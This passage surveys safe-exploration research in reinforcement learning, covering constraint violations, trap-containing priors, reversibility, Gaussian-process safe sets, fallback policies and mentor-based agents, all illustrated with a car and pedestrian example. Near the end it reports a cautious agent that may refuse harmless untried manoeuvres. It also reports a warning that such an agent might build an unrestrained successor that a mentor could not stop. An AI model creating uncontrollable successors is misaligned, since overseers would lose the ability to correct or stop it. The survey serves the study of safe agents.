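Tomilin and colleagues also calculated how far the cost exceeded its limit on average during training on the easiest level, for four of the methods. P3O learned quickly but had the largest excess on seven of the eight tasks. When a humanoid robot had to run below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was more than the cost limit of 25 itself. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID also exceeded the cost limit during training on that task, although all of these methods met it at the end. PPO-PID had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either exceeded the limit. This measure ignores costs below the limit, so a method with a cost of 24 in every episode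 would have a perfect score.

Agents that learned from camera images did worse than those given direct measurements. On five tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, even without a constraint. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward from images and did not reliably meet the limit.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* counted violations during training on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In one, a car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a walled area. CPO had the most violations on the first task, and an unconstrained algorithm whose episodes ended at each violation had the most on the second. The car with a valid safety filter had no violations, and its final return was at least as high as with the other methods. Before each action, this filter simulated the action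 followed by a learned backup policy, and checked that the car could still stop without a violation. The filter therefore needed an accurate simulator and a state known to be safe, which for this car was standing still.

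## How can an agent explore when some mistakes are permanent?

A safety filter can prevent every violation during training if it has an accurate simulator and a state known to be safe. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has neither and cannot safely acquire them by experience, because it discovers a trap by falling into it. Every method of safe exploration therefore relies on some knowledge that the agent did not gain by its own trial and error.

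### Two pedals without labels

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. The agent has no information about which is which.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres from the pedestrian, and has two unlabelled pedals. The agent presses the left one with probability $q$ and the right one otherwise. If the left pedal is the accelerator, the car crashes with probability $q$, and if it is the brake, with probability $1-q$. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no rule for choosing can guarantee a crash risk below a half. A third option, such as staying parked, would let the agent avoid the risk, but it would never earn the reward for driving.

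Giving future rewards more weight doesn't help either. Suppose Heaven pays 1 point per step, Hell pays nothing, and the agent considers the two arrangements equally likely. If we multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, the best policy scores 1 and every learner scores a half on average. The shortfall, called *regret*, averages a half however close $\gamma$ is to 1. If the wrong pedal lost the agent only one step of reward, the average regret would be $(1-\gamma)/2$, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A prior (the agent's initial beliefs about possible worlds) is *unlearnable* if no algorithm's average regret vanishes in this limit. Priors that contain traps are generally unlearnable.

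An exception is an environment where a harmless experiment can reveal the trap. If the car starts in an empty car park, for example, the agent can tap each pedal and find the brake before it meets a pedestrian.

Without such an experiment, the result depends on the agent's prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a two-armed game. One arm pays 1 point 70 per cent of the time, and the other does so 30 per cent of the time. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often can also lose 1,000 points. The reported regrets imply that this loss happens on 1 per cent of pulls and that each run lasts 100 pulls.

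| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky worlds | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |

The worst-case agent judges each arm by the worse of the two possibilities, without assigning a probability to the risky world. It matches the well-informed Bayesian agent when danger is common, but gives up more than half of the 70 points it could expect to earn when danger is rare. Even this agent has some catastrophes, because it doesn't know at first which arm is better and has to pull them to find out. The median regret of 9.6 is the expected loss from pulling the trapped arm once.

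### Agents that try everything

Low regret may be too demanding a goal in a world with traps. However, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a much weaker goal is also dangerous. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. This standard is lenient, since a trapped agent meets it by doing as well as the trap allows. But the agent has to meet it in every environment with computable probabilities, which forces it to keep exploring.

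An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must repeat every computable manoeuvre infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. This includes manoeuvres such as driving at a pedestrian at full throttle. If the agent stopped after any finite number of attempts, it would not be asymptotically optimal in a computable environment that has behaved identically so far but in which one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound falls below 1 per cent after 4,603 attempts.

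Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being so restricted that it cannot destroy itself. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", where expected future reward approaches the maximum, because an agent there would have no reason to explore further.

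The result covers agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, but a car's designer can rule out worlds in which the thousandth collision brings endless reward. A Bayesian agent can achieve a similar effect by weighting each experiment's benefit by how likely that benefit is. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5 points. Another earns nothing until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 point after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected score from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, a further attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring, even though it may miss a better reward.

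### Keeping a way back

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead require the agent to explore only in ways that will probably leave it able to return. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that this method uses Bayesian inference and has no bound on regret.

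The requirement correctly allows the car 20 metres from the pedestrian to brake but not to accelerate, because only after braking can it reverse to where it was. But the agent needs to know before it acts whether it can return, and it may be unsure whether the road is icy. The requirement also forbids harmless irreversible moves, such as passing the pedestrian slowly on a one-way street.

*Leave no Trace*, by Eysenbach and colleagues, trains one policy for the task and a reset policy that returns the agent to its starting state. The reset policy's Q-function estimates how well the agent could get back after a proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over before the agent carries out the action. PAINT, by contrast, requests a reset only after it detects an irreversible state.

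The estimate is reliable only where the reset policy has enough experience. Suppose the car has often returned after braking from 10 m/s at 20 metres, but has never tried this from 25 m/s. With no data at the higher speed, the network may extrapolate from the successes and predict that the car would return. The agent may therefore need a failed return to learn where returning becomes impossible, and that failure could be a collision it can't undo.

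### Assuming that nearby states are alike

An agent can learn about a dangerous state without visiting it if similar states have similar consequences. SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses this idea to estimate an unknown safety value for each state. The estimate and its margin of error come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that treats nearby states as related. The agent starts from a set of states known to be safe. It adds a new state only if the lowest value within the margin of error is high enough, and if it can reach the state and return through other safe states.

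In an invented example, a road is divided into seven patches, numbered 0 to 6. The safety value is the hardest braking that the surface allows, and the car needs at least 3 m/s². The designer assumes that this value changes by at most 1.5 m/s² from one patch to the next. Each measurement is accurate to within 0.5 m/s². On patch 0, the car measures 8 m/s², so the true value is at least 7.5 m/s². Three patches away, it is at least $7.5 - 3 \times 1.5 = 3$ m/s², so patches 1 to 3 are safe. The car drives to patch 3 and measures again.

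| Patch | Measured value | Lower bound | Patches added to the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7.5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | none |

The car never enters patch 6, because the value there could be as low as 2. It stays away even if the true value is 3.5, so it cannot reach any safe road beyond the patch.

The car's safety depends on the assumed rate of change. If patch 1 is a sheet of ice with a value of 1.5, the car still classifies it as safe based on the first measurement and drives onto it. The designer could allow for such abrupt changes by assuming differences of up to 6.5 m/s² per patch, but the lower bound for patch 1 would then be 1, and the car would never leave patch 0.

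*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) shows why some assumption of this kind is necessary. The agent has an *uncertain model*, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. This set must always include the true next state. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever of the possible next states occurs. To enlarge the largest such zone, the agent has to rule out some possible next states for state-action pairs outside it. But the agent can only collect data inside the zone, so it needs a way to use that data to rule out outcomes outside. The paper assumes *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how fast the outcome can change as the state and action change.

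The algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone to remove outcomes that contradict the observations or the continuity assumption. The zone never shrinks, and the model never becomes less certain. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process ends after finitely many rounds in what the paper calls an equilibrium.

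Suppose the car is 20 metres from an obstacle, chooses its speed in whole metres per second, and has brakes that slow it at between 4 and 8 m/s². At 4 m/s², it can stop in time from at most 12 m/s. The agent tests the brakes at that speed and measures 8 m/s². If braking weakens by at most 0.5 m/s² for each additional metre per second, the car will brake at no less than 6.5 m/s² from 15 m/s. It would stop within about 17 metres, so the agent may now drive at 15 m/s. Further tests raise the limit to 16 and then 17 m/s, which is the true limit for brakes of 8 m/s².

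The equilibrium can also be well below the true limit. If braking could weaken by 4 m/s² for each additional metre per second of speed, the test at 12 m/s would guarantee braking of only 4 m/s² at 13 m/s. The car might then need 21 metres to stop, so exploration would end at 12 m/s.

Yang and colleagues report no violations on classic control tasks, and their algorithm converged within a few rounds. The theory requires deterministic dynamics and complete exploration of each zone. Removing every impossible outcome is equivalent to an NP-hard problem, for which no efficient general method is known, so the practical algorithm removes only some.

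### A cautious driver to fall back on

The knowledge can also come as a policy that is already safe, though perhaps slow. Wendl and colleagues start with such a *policy prior*, which they train in a simulator or on recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a more ambitious policy act as long as

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $d$ is the budget for the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the policy prior. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. If the sum reaches the budget, the policy prior takes over.

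For the car, the policy prior might be a cautious policy that brakes whenever a pedestrian is in view. Suppose the new policy proposes accelerating when the car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 20 metres from a pedestrian. If the car accelerated, even the cautious policy could not then prevent a collision, so the estimated risk is high and the cautious policy brakes now. At 100 metres, the car can accelerate for a second and still have enough room to brake.

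The agent trains the new policy in its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the check would hand control to the cautious policy prior. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would still earn, so the agent gains by avoiding a handover only if it can do better than the prior. It also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which leads it to gather data that later make the check less strict.

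Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the limit on expected cost and total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They assume that the dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on their rate of change, and that the initial set of models contains the true one. If the simulator covers only dry and wet roads, the guarantee does not extend to ice. In every state, the policy prior must also have an expected cost no higher than that of the best permitted policy. A driver that can only brake fails this condition because swerving can sometimes prevent a collision that braking cannot. The check also discounts future costs, so late in a long episode it may not be triggered even by a crash that is certain to happen.

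Of the methods compared, only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, controlled at 60 decisions per second, that has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the policy prior's reward while keeping the measured cost within the limit. The limit applies to expected cost, so staying within it does not rule out hitting a tyre.

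### Leaving the experiments to a mentor

A policy prior supplies actions when the agent gets too close to danger. Another approach is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It lets a mentor act at random times, and more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

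Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave −30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over about 7 per cent of its steps to the mentor. Only its exploration is safe, though. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may still enter a trap if those beliefs are wrong.

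Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* (2019) is stricter. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent can still approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The method assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world, but a car's speed and distance almost never repeat exactly, so the agent would have to ask the mentor about nearly every situation.

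An agent therefore has to transfer the mentor's advice between similar states, but similarity alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for advice less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor always avoids one. The agent also has to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

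The 2025 paper combines both assumptions in a theorem about permanent mistakes. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and act separately for $T$ steps, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven therefore loses reward at every later step. For states described by $n$ numbers, there is an algorithm with

$$\text{regret} = O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\big)\Big), \qquad \text{questions} = O\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\big)\Big).$$

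$D$ is the largest distance between any two states that the agent visits. If $D$ stays bounded, both quantities grow more slowly than $T$, so the average regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero. The other symbols come from the theorem's assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed rule from a known class, whose complexity is measured by its VC dimension $d$. The mentor need not be optimal.
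- The next state is partly random. The number $\sigma$ measures how widely its probability is spread.
- Advice transfers between similar states. If the agent is in state $s$ and copies the mentor's action from $s'$, the probabilities of the next states differ from those under the mentor's action in $s$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$.

The agent observes the full state and can measure how far the current state is from states it has asked about. It doesn't need to see any rewards.

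At each step, a standard learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action. The agent then looks for the nearest state where it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If this state is more than $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ away, the agent asks and does what the mentor says. Otherwise it follows the prediction. It also asks at random times to keep improving its predictions.

The proof first bounds the number of wrong predictions. With feedback at every step, the learner would make about $d\log T + 1/\sigma$ mistakes. With questions asked at random on a fraction $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ of the steps, it makes up to $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ times as many. Each mistake that the agent acts on adds at most $L\varepsilon$ of risk, because the mentor recommended the same action in a state at most $\varepsilon$ away. Multiplying the number of mistakes by this risk gives a total proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$,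 apart from the logarithm, so the total risk goes to zero as $T$ grows. A permanent mistake can lose the agent at most 1 point in each of the $T$ steps, so multiplying the total risk by $T$ gives the regret bound.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall extremely slowly. For a car described only by its speed and distance, $n = 2$ and the exponent is 5/6. If all constants are 1 and the logarithm is ignored, the agent asks about 100,000 questions in a million steps, or 10 per cent. The share falls to 1 per cent only after $10^{12}$ steps, which would take about 3,200 years at ten decisions per second. With ten numbers per state, the agent would still ask on more than half of the first million steps.

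The assumptions are also difficult to meet on the road. Suppose the mentor coasts until the pedestrian is 40 metres away and then brakes. At 40.1 metres the mentor is still coasting, so copying the braking action from 40 metres leads to a different next state. If the car's dynamics are deterministic, the two outcomes don't overlap at all, so the assumption requires the situations at 40 and 40.1 metres to be at least $1/L$ apart. The designer would need a description of the state that separates them by that much, which requires knowing roughly where the mentor starts to brake.

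Deterministic dynamics also make $\sigma$ zero. The theorem has a version for this case, but it requires the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity, to be finite. The 2024 paper points out that this dimension is infinite for simple threshold rules, such as "brake below a certain distance" when the threshold can be any number.

Finally, the mentor has to answer before the agent acts. At 15 m/s, the car travels 22.5 metres while a mentor takes 1.5 seconds to respond. If the car first asks when the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the answer comes too late.

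### Allowing for a penalty that never arrives

The agent can also use its own prior to decide when to call the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers a Bayesian agent whose true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The designer gives it a prior under which a reward of $-L$ is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme, which it believes could bring a large loss.

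Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to a future in which every reward is $-L$. Its expected score, normalised so that the best possible is 1, is then at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,p .$$

If the expected score falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. At $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2 per cent probability of $-L$ is enough to trigger this. The agent never actually receives $-L$, as it would a failure penalty, so the designer doesn't have to recognise failures and penalise them.

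The prior covers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For any simple event that has not happened yet, it therefore gives noticeable weight to a world in which the event triggers $-L$ forever. Past rewards cannot rule out this world, because the event has never occurred. The theorem states that the agent's own policy will never be the first to trigger an event $E$ if

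$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $C$ is a constant. Each additional bit doubles the required $L$.

For the car, $E$ might be "the car accelerates with a pedestrian less than 20 metres ahead". If $L$ is large enough and no mentor ever does this, the agent won't either. The protection is weaker for actions that are dangerous only in unusual conditions. Suppose the mentors often drive at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind another car, on dry roads. Doing the same on ice is a new event only if a program can distinguish ice in the agent's observations, and that program may be long.

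The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, to learn from it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's expected future reward is close to or above its best mentor's on all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. This result alone does not show that the agent avoids traps, because it compares the two from the agent's current situation, and a mentor would also do badly if that situation were a trap. Avoiding traps depends on the safety theorem and on mentors who don't enter traps themselves.

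A larger $L$ protects against more complicated events but can make the agent call for help more often. The proven limit on the expected number of safety handovers is

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true environment. At $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, this is about 7 million steps. The number is finite, so the share of steps with a safety handover still goes to zero.

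The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may refuse a harmless manoeuvre that no mentor has tried. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior is incomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation.
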